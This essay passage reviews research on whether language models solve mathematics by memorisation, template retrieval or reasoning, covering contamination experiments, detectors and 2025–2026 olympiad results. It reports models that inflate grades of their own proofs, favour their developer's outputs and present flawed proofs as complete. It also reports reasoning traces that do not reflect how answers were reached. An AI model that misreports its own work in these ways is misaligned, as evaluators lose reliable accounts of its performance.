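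All 18 models in the experiment did worse after the hard changes, but the researchers had also intentionally made the problems harder. To estimate how much of the drop came from memorization, they read 20 of o1-mini's failures on problems whose easier versions it had solved. They attributed 40% of these to memorized methods that no longer applied. The model failed about a fifth of all the problems despite solving their easier versions, so memorized methods would account for around 8 percentage points, roughly half of its drop. With only 20 cases, the true share of the drop could easily be a quarter or three quarters.

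This is probably the best evidence for template retrieval in any of these experiments. Yet o1-mini still solved more than three quarters of the problems when the usual method no longer worked. Anyone defending template retrieval has to assume that the model had another suitable template for most of the problems.

### Reworked olympiad problems

In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), Luong, Hwang and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied the idea to 400 olympiad problems with short answers. They renamed points, changed numbers, added irrelevant details or rewrote the equations. Here is an original problem beside its altered version, both slightly reworded. The answers follow from the argument below.

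| | Original (Austria, 2017) | Altered version |
|---|---|---|
| Given | Positive numbers x, y, z with 16xyz = (x + y)²(x + z)² | Sides a, b, c of a triangle with a²b² = 2(a + b − c)(b + c − a)(c + a − b) |
| Find | The largest value of x + y + z | The largest value of a + b + c |
| Answer | 4 | 8 |

Although the two problems look unrelated, the same inequality settles both. If x = a + b − c, y = b + c − a and z = c + a − b, then x + y = 2b, x + z = 2a and x + y + z = a + b + c, so the altered condition becomes 32xyz = (x + y)²(x + z)². The product (x + y)(x + z) equals x(x + y + z) + yz, which is at least 2√(xyz(x + y + z)). Squaring gives (x + y)²(x + z)² ≥ 4xyz(x + y + z), so the sum x + y + z is at most 4 in the original and 8 in the altered version. A model that repeated the old answer would give 4 for the altered problem, while one that had memorized the method would only need to recognize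 the original problem in its new form.

Five models took both versions of the whole set, and none lost much. Grok 4 fell from 75.0% to 73.1%, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 71.7% to 68.2%, and o3 from 63.9% to 61.1%. The largest drop was 3.5 points, or about 14 problems in 400. (The text of the paper mentions a gap of 11.2% for o4-mini, but its own overall scores for that model are 71.4% and 67.9%.)

These alterations mostly preserve the method, so they are best compared with the simple changes in MATH-Perturb, which lowered GPT-4o's score by 5 points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by 6 on much easier problems. Huang and colleagues note that Srivastava and colleagues had earlier varied the numbers in MATH problems and found relative drops of 58% to 80% among models no better than GPT-4. The tests differ, but sensitivity to changed numbers and wording seems to have gone from severe to minor between GPT-4 and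 the models of mid-2025. This is hard to reconcile with verbatim recall, but it is only weak evidence against template retrieval.

Luong and colleagues also compared public proof problems with new ones. Grok 4 Heavy earned 76.2% of the points on the 2025 USA olympiad, which was already public when xAI released the model, and 11.1% on 18 problems that olympiad medallists had written for the test. Grok got zero on three of the new problems because it failed to respond, but full marks on those would have raised its score only to 27.8%. o3 scored 52.4% on the olympiad and 15.1% on the new problems, while Google's own Gemini Deep Think scored 69.0% and 61.1%.

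The researchers suspect that some models were overfitted to the public problems. Grok's gap is hard to explain otherwise, although the USA olympiad has only six problems and the new ones may have been harder. GPT-5 scored low on both, at 19.0% and 15.9%. Gemini's even performance may be less informative because Google used this benchmark while developing the model. On the leaderboard that Luong and colleagues updated in November 2025, GPT-5 Pro scored 35.7% on the olympiad and 29.4% on the new problems, a much smaller gap than Grok's.

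### Changing the rules of arithmetic

*MATHEMAGIC* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) uses easy arithmetic problems with altered rules. Under one rule, the solver reverses the digits of every number, calculates, then reverses the result. So 123 + 10 becomes 321 + 1 = 322, and the answer is 223. Other rules swap the meanings of plus and times or add a constant to every result. Ordinary answers are right only about 20% of the time, which puts a model that has memorized ordinary arithmetic at a disadvantage.

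When the researchers gave the models 512 worked examples without stating the rule, GPT-5 inferred the rule and answered 87.2% of the questions correctly. GPT-4o-mini scored 47.2%, and the largest Qwen2.5 model scored 51.1%. When the researchers also stated the rule in words, GPT-5 scored 96.4% and GPT-4o-mini 76.9%. With few examples, the typical mistake was to use ordinary arithmetic instead of the rule.

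Extra training in mathematics could make this worse. With 64 examples, the general version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 34.7% and the version specialized for mathematics scored 20.4%, about what a model would score by using ordinary arithmetic. A good score on standard problems can evidently come with less flexibility on others, though GPT-5's results show that it doesn't have to.

### Planting copies in the training data

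All of these experiments rely on guesses about what was in a model's training data. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* by training dozens of language models from scratch. They mixed between 0 and 3,162 copies of the 5,000-problem MATH test set into otherwise clean text. The models were tiny, with 34 million to 344 million parameters.

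With up to about ten planted copies of the problems, scores stayed near those of clean models. At around 100 copies they rose sharply, and larger models gained more than smaller ones from the same number of copies. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed their numbers, scores fell to between 0% and 0.04%, or at most two problems in 5,000. The models had learned almost nothing they could use on a slightly different question, which makes this a real case of verbatim recall.

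The test set is about 1.4 million tokens long and the largest model trained on roughly 6.9 billion, so 100 copies made up about 2% of its training data. A few stray copies make up a far smaller share of the trillions of words used to train a leading model.

Even one copy left a trace, however. The researchers measured the loss, which is lower the more probable a model finds the official solutions, and fitted a formula to it:

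loss = E + C₀ × (computing power)^(−α)

Here E is the loss that would remain with unlimited computing power. It fell from 3.594 with no copies to 0.0347 with 316. At that limit, a clean model would give each correct next token an average probability of about 3%, and a model trained with 316 copies about 97%. Almost every model trained with a single copy had a lower loss than the estimated limit for clean training. A model can therefore measurably memorize a test without scoring higher on it.

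Later steps can weaken the memory:

- **More training on fresh text** diluted the planted copies. Contaminated models became worse at predicting the test solutions, while clean ones improved.
- **Further training on MATH's practice problems** helped models that had seen fewer than ten copies of the test and hurt those that had seen more, apparently because they forgot the memorized solutions faster than they learned to solve problems.
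- **Randomness in choosing tokens** hurt recitation badly. When the researchers raised it from zero to a standard setting, called temperature 1, scores fell by a factor of up to 40 in heavily contaminated models and by about 2 in lightly contaminated ones.

Randomness also reduced accuracy more on longer solutions. In the largest model with 316 copies, that much randomness removed about 45% of the accuracy on solutions of up to 100 tokens and nearly all of it on solutions of 400. A reasoning model that writes thousands of tokens, with some randomness in each, is therefore unlikely to be reciting a stored solution from start to finish. It could still recall the final answer, which is only a few tokens long. That seems to be what happened when Claude Opus 4.5 gave the right AIME answer after arithmetic that led to a different one.

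The experiment cannot show how contamination affects a capable model. These models solved almost nothing without planted copies, so they lacked the skill to use a partly memorized idea. A stronger model might gain more from a single copy by recalling one key step and working out the rest.

### Why detectors fail on reasoning models

This would matter little if outsiders could detect contamination in a finished model. Detectors usually rely on a model's tendency to assign higher probability to text it trained on. In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten detectors on models they had contaminated themselves.

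In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on clean material plus worked solutions to half the questions in six benchmarks. It scored 47.2% on average, compared with 38.4% for the same model trained on clean material alone. The best detector ranked a question the model had trained on above an unseen one 89% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Using that detector requires rough knowledge of what the training data looked like. Simpler detectors ranked the pair correctly about 73% of the time.

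Wang and colleagues then ran a short round of reinforcement learning on clean problems. All ten detectors got worse, and kept getting worse as training continued. Most of the score inflation remained, with the contaminated model at 45.6% and the clean one at 40.5%. They traced the detectors' decline to the same kind of limit on probability changes that explains the random-reward results. Training only on correct attempts left the evidence of contamination intact, but adding the limit weakened it.

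Detection was even worse when the researchers trained already finished reasoning models on worked solutions to test questions, with almost every detector doing little better than guessing. The detectors failed because the models also became more confident about unseen questions of the same type. This suggests that the models had learned something more general than the individual solutions, so this kind of contamination need not involve verbatim recall.

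A clean verdict from a detector is therefore worth little for a reasoning model.

### Training on one kind of problem and testing on another

In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues studied how far a model can generalise beyond the problems it has just been trained on. They wrote programs that generate problems from 40 templates, trained Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning on 1,000 problems at a time, and tested it in three ways.

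**Explorative** tests use more complex problems of the kind the model trained on. On logic puzzles, its accuracy rose from 30% to 91% at the practised levels and to 83% on harder puzzles. In geometry, it improved by 31 points at the practised levels and 8 points beyond them. But when the model had to find the greatest common divisor of large numbers, its accuracy at the highest level stayed at 3%, even after training on all the levels below.

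**Compositional** tests require two skills that the model has practised only separately. In one test, the model practised finding common divisors of whole numbers and finding the roots of polynomials, then had to find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials. Practice often raised scores on the separate skills a great deal, in one case from 13% to 69%, but scores on problems that needed both typically rose by less than 6 points. The model combined closely related skills somewhat better.

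**Transformative** tests look like the practice problems but defeat the practised method. In training, the model solved cubic equations by trying likely fractions. The test included

x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x − 4 = 0,

which has no such root. The trick is to write x = t − 2/t. The left side then collapses to t⁵ − 32/t⁵ − 4, and multiplying by t⁵ gives a quadratic equation in t⁵ with solutions 8 and −4. Either one leads to x = ⁵√8 − ⁵√4, about 0.196. On tests of this kind the trained model often scored 0%. In one case, finding the rank of a matrix, training lowered its accuracy from 70% to 40%.

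This model's results fit template retrieval well. It extended a practised method, but rarely combined two and almost never replaced one. But the experiment measures what practice on 1,000 problems adds to a small model, not what language models in general can do. The transformative problems are also new only relative to that practice. The substitution above is an old algebraic trick that a larger model might have found in its original training data, so a larger model's success on the equation would be harder to interpret than a failure.

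### Right answers after invalid traces

The experiments in *Beyond Semantics* cast doubt on treating a valid argument in a model's reasoning trace as a sign that the model reasoned, and on treating a nonsensical argument as a sign that it retrieved the answer.

Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and three colleagues trained models of about 380 million parameters to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Each training example contained a maze, a trace of a standard search algorithm solving it, and the correct path. The researchers chose mazes over mathematics because a program could check every step of a model's trace. One model solved 56.2% of the mazes in one family, but only 81.1% of its correct paths came after a valid trace. Another model, tested on harder mazes than it had trained on, solved 16.2%, and barely half of those solutions had valid traces.

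The researchers then paired each training maze with the trace of a different maze, so the traces had the right form but irrelevant content. In the first family, accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%. In a second family, models trained with no trace solved 10.0% of the mazes, those trained with correct traces solved 79.9%, and those trained with swapped traces solved 83.3%. Reinforcement learning widened the gap between accuracy and trace validity. In the first family, it raised the normally trained model's accuracy to 89.1%, while the share of valid traces fell to 43.4%.

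In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), Kambhampati draws on such results to suggest that a trace works like mumbling to jog one's memory. On this view, the words hardly matter as long as they make the model more likely to retrieve something useful. Kambhampati calls this a working hypothesis, and the maze results don't fit it well. A computer generated the test mazes at random, so there was no stored path to retrieve. The models must have learned some procedure that works on new mazes, even though the trace does not record it. An invalid trace is evidence against reading the trace as an account of how the model found its answer, but not evidence that the model looked the answer up.

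Other work describes how a trace could be useful without being readable. *State over Tokens* (2025) treats the trace as a store that carries a computation's state from one step to the next. In *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025), researchers deleted everything from the traces except numbers and symbols, and performance barely changed. The intermediate results did matter in that study, unlike the contents of the swapped maze traces, so the role of a trace probably depends on the task. Quanta Magazine also reports an experiment on large open reasoning models in which 30% to 60% of the steps barely affected the answers to mathematics questions.

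A proof, unlike a reasoning trace, is the answer itself, and graders can check it no matter how strange the working before it was.

### From small models to the strongest ones

Planting copies or choosing the training problems requires control over a model's training, and most detectors need the model's probabilities. Outsiders have neither for the leading commercial models, so the models in the planting and maze experiments had fewer than 400 million parameters, and most of the others had 7 or 8 billion. The altered problems are the main exception, because anyone can put them to a commercial model.

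The findings about memory probably apply to leading models too. In the planting experiment, larger models gained more from the same number of planted copies, and Anthropic has found reworded AIME problems in its own training data. A leading model has very likely memorized parts of the MATH benchmark.

The findings about rigidity apply less well to newer models. By 2025, strong models' scores fell only slightly when a problem's numbers were changed, and GPT-5 adapted to new rules of arithmetic far better than GPT-4o-mini. In MATH-Perturb, the hard changes lowered GPT-4o's score by about 28 points and o1-mini's by about 16. But those models date from 2024, and their successors would have to take a similar test to show whether the remaining weakness has gone.

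Evidence is scarcest on whether models can combine and replace methods. Sun and colleagues tested four strong models from early 2025, including o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, and found that accuracy fell from near-perfect to near zero as the problems grew more complex. But the more complex problems were longer versions of familiar tasks, and some failures occurred because the models declined to carry out tedious calculations. The results therefore do not show whether a strong model can drop a method that has stopped working.

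Every researcher Quanta Magazine interviewed accepted that failures in small open models may not generalize to the latest commercial ones. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI dismissed a well-known set of negative results from Apple as a quirk of obsolete models, absent from GPT-5.5 and its successors. Outsiders can check that claim by repeating Apple's puzzles, but they can't repeat the trace experiments because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish their models' raw traces.

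## Proof contests from the 2025 USA olympiad to the 2026 perfect scores

On AIME, a correct number earns full marks however the student found it. The strongest entrants go on to the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), where they must write complete proofs, and a few of them reach the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Both olympiads give students three problems on each of two days, with four and a half hours a day. Graders award up to 7 points per problem, so a perfect score is 42.

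Unfinished proofs earn few points. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) reproduces a scoring guide that gives 7 points for a complete and rigorous proof, 6 for one with small slips, and 1 for substantial progress of a kind that the guidelines list in advance. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, reports that a right answer without a proof earns at most 1 point at the IMO. Medals depend on rank, and roughly the top 8% of entrants win gold, so the score needed for gold falls when the problems are hard. It was 29 in 2024, 35 in 2025 and 29 in 2026.

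### Near-zero scores on the 2025 USA olympiad

The 2025 USA olympiad took place on 19 and 20 March. Within hours of the problems' release, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues gave them to six reasoning models for *Proof or Bluff?* (2025). Each model wrote four solutions to each problem. Two judges graded every solution without knowing which model had written it. All the judges had been on a national IMO team or reached the final stage of selection for one. The olympiad publishes no marking scheme, so the researchers checked solutions from a problem-solving forum and used them to build their own.

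None of the six models scored above 5%. OpenAI's o3-mini, which had solved 86.7% of the AIME problems a month earlier, averaged 0.9 points out of 42.

Problem 5 shows how both results could be true of the same model. The solver raises every entry in row n of Pascal's triangle to the power k, adds up the results and divides by n + 1. The task is to find every k that gives a whole number for all n. Row 2 is 1, 2, 1, which gives (2 + 2ᵏ) ÷ 3, a whole number only when k is even. A few more rows suggest, correctly, that every even k works. The solver could stop there on AIME, but the olympiad also requires a proof that every even k works for every row. That proof is most of the work, and no model averaged more than 0.3 points out of 7. One model, QwQ, worked out that all even numbers qualify but gave its final answer as 2. Petrov and colleagues blame training that rewards a single answer in a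 marked box.

Most failures came from faulty logic, while the algebra was mostly sound. The models skipped essential steps by calling them trivial, or checked small cases and assumed the pattern continued. They also tended to try the same wrong approach in all four attempts.

In *Reports of LLMs mastering math have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis were less troubled by the low scores than by how the models failed. Many professional mathematicians would struggle with these problems too. But students usually know when they haven't solved a problem, whereas the models presented every broken proof as finished. Marcus and Davis thought the important challenge was getting a model to say "I give up". They also discussed a reply from the economist Kevin Bryan about the effect of better prompting, and said that anyone who expected it to raise the scores should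 have to show that it did.

The scores fit template retrieval, since a model with a stock of standard methods should fail most olympiad problems. They fit a lack of practice equally well, since developers had trained these models on problems with short answers that a program could check and had given them much less practice in writing proofs. If the models lacked only practice, later models should improve quickly on fresh proof problems, whereas a general limit in handling new problems should be harder to remove.

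Problem 3 was connected to Gabriel graphs, a topic few contestants would know. Epoch AI found that several models recognized the connection but still couldn't solve the problem, which also counts against explaining the models' results by retrieval alone.

### Later scores on the same paper

Petrov and colleagues later tested five more models. The best was a May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, with 12.6 points, or 30%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 10.3. Nearly all their points came from Problems 1 and 4, the two easiest. o3 was a small exception to the complaint about false confidence, because it twice responded that it could not give a rigorous solution to Problem 2. Also in May 2025, Google announced that Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini uses far more computing power on a question, had solved Problem 2.

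Solutions to this exam were already public by the time of Google DeepMind's work on reworked olympiad problems, so the higher scores in that work are weak evidence of how models handle new problems. Google DeepMind also gave o3 52.4%, while Petrov and colleagues' judges had given the same model 9.1 points, or 22%. Different runs and graders can evidently change a total on six problems by more than ten points.

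Models graded the proofs less reliably than humans did. Petrov and colleagues gave o3-mini the marking scheme and a correct solution and asked it to grade the models' proofs. It gave its own proofs an average of 19.5 points, while human graders gave them 0.9. Another OpenAI model, o4-mini, came closer to the human grades but favoured solutions by OpenAI's models. Scores assigned only by a model therefore need some human checking.

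### Two gold-medal scores in July 2025

At the 2024 IMO, Google DeepMind had come within a point of gold with two specialized systems. AlphaProof, which writes proofs in Lean, solved three problems, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved the only geometry problem, for a total of 28 points. People first had to translate the problems into formal language. One solution took minutes, but others took up to three days.

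In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model and a version of Gemini Deep Think each scored 35 out of 42 on the International Mathematical Olympiad, with full marks on Problems 1 to 5 and none on Problem 6. Both wrote their proofs in ordinary mathematical English. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes an announcement by OpenAI's Alexander Wei, who said that OpenAI's model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or the internet. Deep Think also kept to the students' time limit.

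The two companies had their proofs graded differently. Google DeepMind took part officially, and IMO coordinators graded its proofs. The Himalaya Times (2025) reported that the coordinators found most of the proofs easy to follow. OpenAI did not enter. Three former IMO medalists independently graded each of its proofs, and the company announced the result on the weekend before the official results came out. Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI Chatbots Claim Gold at International Math Olympiad* reports that the timing went against the organizers' wishes. In a statement reproduced by Willison, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, pointedly said that his company had waited, as the IMO board had asked, until experts had verified the results and the students had received the recognition they deserved.

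The mathematician Terence Tao objected to the lack of a common test method. *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?* (Marcus, 2025, with Davis) quotes a post in which he warned against "apples-to-apples comparisons" between AI systems, or between AI systems and students, when the teams choose their own conditions. He refused to comment on any self-reported result whose method the company had not disclosed before the contest.

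This objection concerns how the companies got the proofs, and casts little doubt on the proofs themselves, which outsiders could read. A thousand attempts with a person choosing the best would be a different achievement from a single attempt, even if the final text were the same. Official grading did not entirely settle this for Google either. Marcus and Davis write that the IMO supervised Deep Think's run, but according to Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition*, the organizers could not confirm how much computing power either company had used or whether people had been involved.

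Neither company disclosed much about training. Google said it had used new reinforcement learning techniques on multi-step reasoning and theorem-proving data, given the model a collection of high-quality solutions, and added general advice on IMO problems to its instructions. OpenAI said only that its methods were general-purpose. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* adds that a team of three spent two months applying reinforcement learning to tasks whose results are hard to check, and used no formal proof tools. Marcus and Davis called the scores "awfully impressive" but saw little reason to assume that the undisclosed techniques would work on other kinds of problems.

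Publicly available models did much worse. When MathArena gave them the same problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with an average of 13 out of 42, and no other model averaged more than 7. Even these scores relied on a scaffold that had each model write 32 solutions and judge them against one another in a knockout tournament.

Yichen Huang and Lin Yang closed most of the gap with a better scaffold. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro repeatedly draft a proof, check it for errors and revise it, and it solved the same five problems as the experimental systems. Their prompts for two of the problems included specific hints, so they deserve part of the credit for those solutions. But the other three had no such hints, and on those the model, which MathArena had scored at 13 points, gained a great deal from having to check its work. This partly meets Marcus and Davis's demand for evidence that the way people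 use a model matters.

### Problem 3 and Problem 6

Problem 3 was the hardest that the systems solved. It concerns functions f that turn positive whole numbers into positive whole numbers and satisfy one condition for all a and b:

f(a) divides bᵃ − f(b)^f(a)

For example, f(n) = n qualifies because the right-hand side is then always zero. The problem is to find the smallest constant c such that f(n) is at most cn for every n and every such function. The proof below follows the outline of a solution by Evan Chen, who coaches the US team, as given in Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025).

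1. Set a and b both equal to n. Then f(n) divides nⁿ − f(n)^f(n). It also divides f(n)^f(n), so it must divide nⁿ. For a prime p, this means that f(p) is either 1 or a power of p.
2. Suppose f(p) is greater than 1 for some odd prime p. Setting a = p shows that p divides bᵖ − f(b)^f(p) for every b. Raising a number to the power p does not change its remainder on division by p, and f(p) is a power of p, so p divides b − f(b). Now take any prime q that does not leave remainder 1 on division by p. Since p divides q − f(q), f(q) can't be 1, and the same argument shows that q also divides b − f(b). There are infinitely many such primes q, and only zero is divisible by all of them, so f(b) = b for every b. Any other function in the problem must therefore have f(p) = 1 for all odd primes.
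3. For those other functions, suppose an odd prime r divides f(n). By step 1, r divides n. Setting a = n and b = r shows that r divides rⁿ − 1, which is impossible. Every f(n) is therefore a power of 2.
4. Set b = 3. Since f(3) = 1, f(n) divides 3ⁿ − 1. When n is even, the largest power of 2 that divides 3ⁿ − 1 is four times the largest that divides n. When n is odd, nⁿ is odd, so f(n) = 1. Either way, f(n) is at most 4n.
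5. Let f(n) be 1 for odd n, 16 for n = 4, and 2 for every other even n. This function satisfies the condition, and f(4) is exactly 4 × 4. The answer is therefore 4.

Both systems took this route with minor variations, and step 3 is essentially OpenAI's version. Most of the work is substituting simple values, particularly primes, into the condition, which a student who has practised such problems would try first.

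Problem 6 asks for the fewest rectangular tiles that can lie on a 2025-by-2025 grid, without overlapping, so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square. The obvious plan, which leaves a diagonal uncovered and lays a strip on each side of the gap in every row, takes 4,048 tiles, but a pinwheel pattern takes only 2,112. On a 4-by-4 grid, the diagonal plan takes 6 tiles. The pinwheel puts the gaps in columns 2, 4, 1 and 3 of successive rows, so that one 2-by-2 tile in the middle and four 1-by-2 tiles around it cover everything else, for a total of 5.

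Proving that no arrangement uses fewer tiles is harder still. One proof relies on an idea that nothing in the question suggests. It looks at the longest chain of gaps that moves steadily right going down the grid, and the longest that moves steadily left. It shows that the number of tiles is at least 2,025 plus the lengths of the two chains, minus 3. The product of the two lengths is always at least 2,025, so their sum is at least 90, and at least 2,025 + 90 − 3 = 2,112 tiles are needed.

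Only six of the 630 students solved Problem 6 completely. No AI system found even the correct answer, 2,112, as far as Epoch AI could tell from the scores. OpenAI's researchers said their model had recognized that it had not solved the problem, which is what Marcus and Davis had asked for after the USA olympiad.

### How much new ability the medals revealed

Evan Chen publishes a rating of each olympiad problem's difficulty on the Math Olympiad Hardness Scale (MOHS). The scale rises in steps of 5, and a problem rated 50 is exceptionally hard. Epoch AI used these ratings to argue that we learned little from the gold medals.

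| Problem | Subject | Rating | Epoch AI's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | One insight solves it; the systems relied on lengthy algebra |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | A long grind |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | The obvious approach works |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Straightforward division into cases |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | The obvious approach works |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | Needs creativity and abstraction; unsolved |

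In May 2025, Deep Think succeeded on Problem 2 of the USA olympiad, which had a difficulty rating of 30. AlphaProof had already solved a problem rated 40 in 2024. The five problems that AI systems solved at the 2025 IMO were all rated 25 or less, so solving them did not show a new level of ability. Problem 6, rated 50, was so much harder that failing it ruled out only very rapid progress. The exam had no problems between these levels. Since 2000, only one other IMO has had five problems rated 25 or less, and only two other problems have been rated 50.

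Epoch AI credits the models with reliability, because each model had only one submission and all five proofs were free of logical gaps. This deserves more weight than Epoch AI gives it. If a model had a 60% chance of solving each problem, and the chances were independent, it would solve all five only about 8% of the time. It would need about an 87% chance on each problem to have a 50% chance of solving all five. Such reliability also matters for research, where a single false step can invalidate a long proof.

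The ratings also measure difficulty for people. Problem 1 had the lowest rating, but no public model solved it on MathArena, while Gemini 2.5 Pro solved Problem 3, which was rated 25. Problem 1 is about lines covering a triangle of points. Chen can reduce it to a small case in one sentence, by noticing that removing the points along one side leaves a smaller triangle. The experimental systems needed paragraphs of algebra for the same step. Epoch AI guesses that they succeeded simply because they had more time to think. If so, extra thinking got them past a weakness that had stopped every public model, and no one could have predicted that from the ratings.

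Epoch AI's forecast before the contest is another reason to question its verdict. Epoch gave only a 5% chance that a language model would either solve Problem 3 or 6 or produce a creative solution, and two systems then solved Problem 3. However, Epoch had assumed a typical Problem 3, and this one was unusually easy.

The comparison with AlphaProof is also less damaging than it looks from the numbers. According to Epoch AI, AlphaProof solved its hardest problem, rated 40, by applying the given condition over and over in a tedious case-by-case analysis. AlphaProof was also a specialized Lean system that could take days, so its result did not show that a general-purpose language model could write five correct proofs in a few hours.

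Epoch AI has the better evidence on creativity, though. In a later analysis, it gave the public version of Deep Think two problems from the 2024 IMO that require a more inventive approach, ten times each. The model failed every time, though Google had acknowledged that this version was weaker than the medal-winning one. In 2025, no model solved a problem rated 40 or more from that year's USA olympiad or IMO.

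So the medals were good evidence that models had learned to write proofs reliably, as the practice explanation had predicted. They also added to the evidence against verbatim recall, since a model is unlikely to produce a complete proof by luck, but they were much weaker evidence against template retrieval. Trying small values and primes is a template, although step 2 of Problem 3 requires the solver to see how one prime constrains infinitely many others.

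### From the 2026 USA olympiad to the perfect scores in Shanghai

A year after *Proof or Bluff?*, GPT-5.4 scored 95% on the 2026 USA olympiad, according to *GPT-5.4 Scores 95% on USAMO 2026*, an Intelligibberish blog post about MathArena's results. The models MathArena tested averaged 93.5% on Problem 4, the easiest, but 58.3% on Problem 5 and 49.4% on Problem 6. They still tended to use coordinates rather than the geometric arguments that people use. Three judge models did much of the grading, in a procedure designed to limit the bias that Petrov and colleagues had found.

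The IMO followed in Shanghai in July. For the first time, AI systems achieved perfect scores under the contest's official grading. Chen's *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (2026), in the South China Morning Post, reported that one was dots-note-3.0, a model from the Chinese social media company RedNote. Huawei announced the same result for its system, Celia. According to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. ШІ вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026), companies received the problems only after the students had sat the exam and had to submit their solutions by a deadline. RedNote said the rules strictly forbade human help. These conditions were much closer to the common test Tao had asked for, although the companies still chose how much computing power to use.

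Nvidia, which also entered officially, published a far fuller account, *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026). It describes a scaffold around three versions of Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3 Ultra, with no internet access, outside tools or formal proof checker. For each problem, the models first write 384 proofs under eight sets of instructions, such as searching for a counterexample or breaking the problem into smaller claims. Two of the versions then judge each proof eight times apiece, and the system accepts a proof only if they judge it complete all 16 times. If none passes, the scaffold sends up to 16 of the best attempts back for revision with criticisms, for at most eight rounds.

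The official graders gave Nvidia's entry 30 points, one more than it needed for gold. It earned full marks on four problems and one point each on Problems 3 and 6. The system's own judges had put the total at about 32, and a separate panel of models made the same mistake, with all the excess coming from Problems 3 and 6. This error is much smaller than o3-mini's in 2025, but models still gave too much credit to flawed proofs on the hardest questions.

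According to Anthropic's system card, Claude Opus 5 wrote four solutions to each problem without a scaffold or tools, and a panel of three models judged all 24 correct. Two of the three judges were Anthropic's own models, and a model had drafted the marking scheme. Human experts then graded one solution per problem, which Anthropic had specified in advance, and gave all six full marks. For another test in the same card, Anthropic chose problems from June 2026 so that they would be newer than the model's training data. The July olympiad should therefore be newer too.

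Experts graded only six of the solutions, and a model that solves 61% of such problems would get all six right about one time in twenty. The experts' grades alone therefore don't prove near-perfect reliability. Model judges graded the other 18 solutions, which strengthen the case only to the extent that those judges can be trusted.

A single attempt by Claude could use at most 256,000 tokens. Nvidia's system generated about 707 million tokens to find its six submitted proofs, or about 118 million per problem, roughly 460 times Claude's limit. A skeptic could call Nvidia's result a search through many guesses, but not Claude's.

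Hasan, Schaffield and colleagues (*AutoFyn Technical Report*, 2026) ran five models on the same exam, using each developer's own coding scaffold and the researchers' own. They gave 7 points only for a complete argument and none if an essential step lacked a proof. Other models audited the solutions, and three past IMO medalists reviewed the audits.

| System | Conditions | Final check on the grades | Points out of 42 |
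|---|---|---|---|
| RedNote dots-note-3.0 | Official entry | IMO | 42 |
| Huawei Celia | Official entry | IMO | 42 |
| Nvidia Nemotron | Official entry, scaffold | IMO | 30 |
| Claude Opus 5 | No scaffold or tools | Experts, one solution per problem | 42 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Developer's scaffold / AutoFyn | Past medalists | 42 / 42 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Developer's scaffold / AutoFyn | Past medalists | 40 / 42 |
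| Claude Opus 4.8 | Developer's scaffold / AutoFyn | Past medalists | 28.0 / 34.7 |
| GLM 5.2 | Developer's scaffold / AutoFyn | Past medalists | 20.7 / 32.0 |

These scaffolds differed in whether and how a model could retrieve outside material, so a model might have found a posted solution. But if that had been easy, the weaker models should have benefited too. Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM 5.2 each took the paper three times per scaffold, and none solved Problem 3 in any of the 18 runs.

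*Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 and the open model Kimi K3, each using a scaffold, solved formal versions of all six problems. Lean, rather than graders, checked the proofs.

Seven of the 666 students in Shanghai also scored 42, according to an AFP report in GMA Network. Each student had nine hours and worked with pen and paper. In 2025, five students scored 42, and no AI system did. By this measure, the best models went in one year from tying with dozens of gold medalists to tying with the top 1% of entrants.

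### Whether the hardest 2026 problems were a better test

The leading systems all solved the same five problems on the 2025 exam and all failed the sixth, so the exam could not separate them. The 2026 exam separated systems better. The strongest models solved both Problem 3 and Problem 6, while Nvidia's system solved neither, and the three weaker models in Hasan and colleagues' test failed Problem 3. Even when Nvidia's researchers let the search for Problem 6 run for more than eight hours, independent mathematicians gave the result only 4 points out of 7.

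The paper also seems to have been hard for people. Five complete solutions are worth 35 points, the minimum for gold in 2025, but 29 points were enough in 2026. A problem that models find hard can be easy for students, as Problem 1 showed in 2025, so it helps that the 2026 paper seems to have been hard for both. It was therefore the harder test that Epoch AI had found missing, and the best systems passed it.

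It is less clear that the systems passed by being creative. A proof can earn a 7 through a long calculation as well as through a new idea, and AlphaProof has already shown that brute force can solve a very hard olympiad problem. Telling the difference requires comparing the systems' proofs of Problems 3 and 6 with the students' proofs, as Epoch AI did for 2025.

Even so, template retrieval is harder to defend after Shanghai than after the 2025 contest. Its defenders must now assume that a model already has methods for every problem on a paper that only 7 of 666 students completed.

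## FrontierMath, a benchmark of unpublished problems

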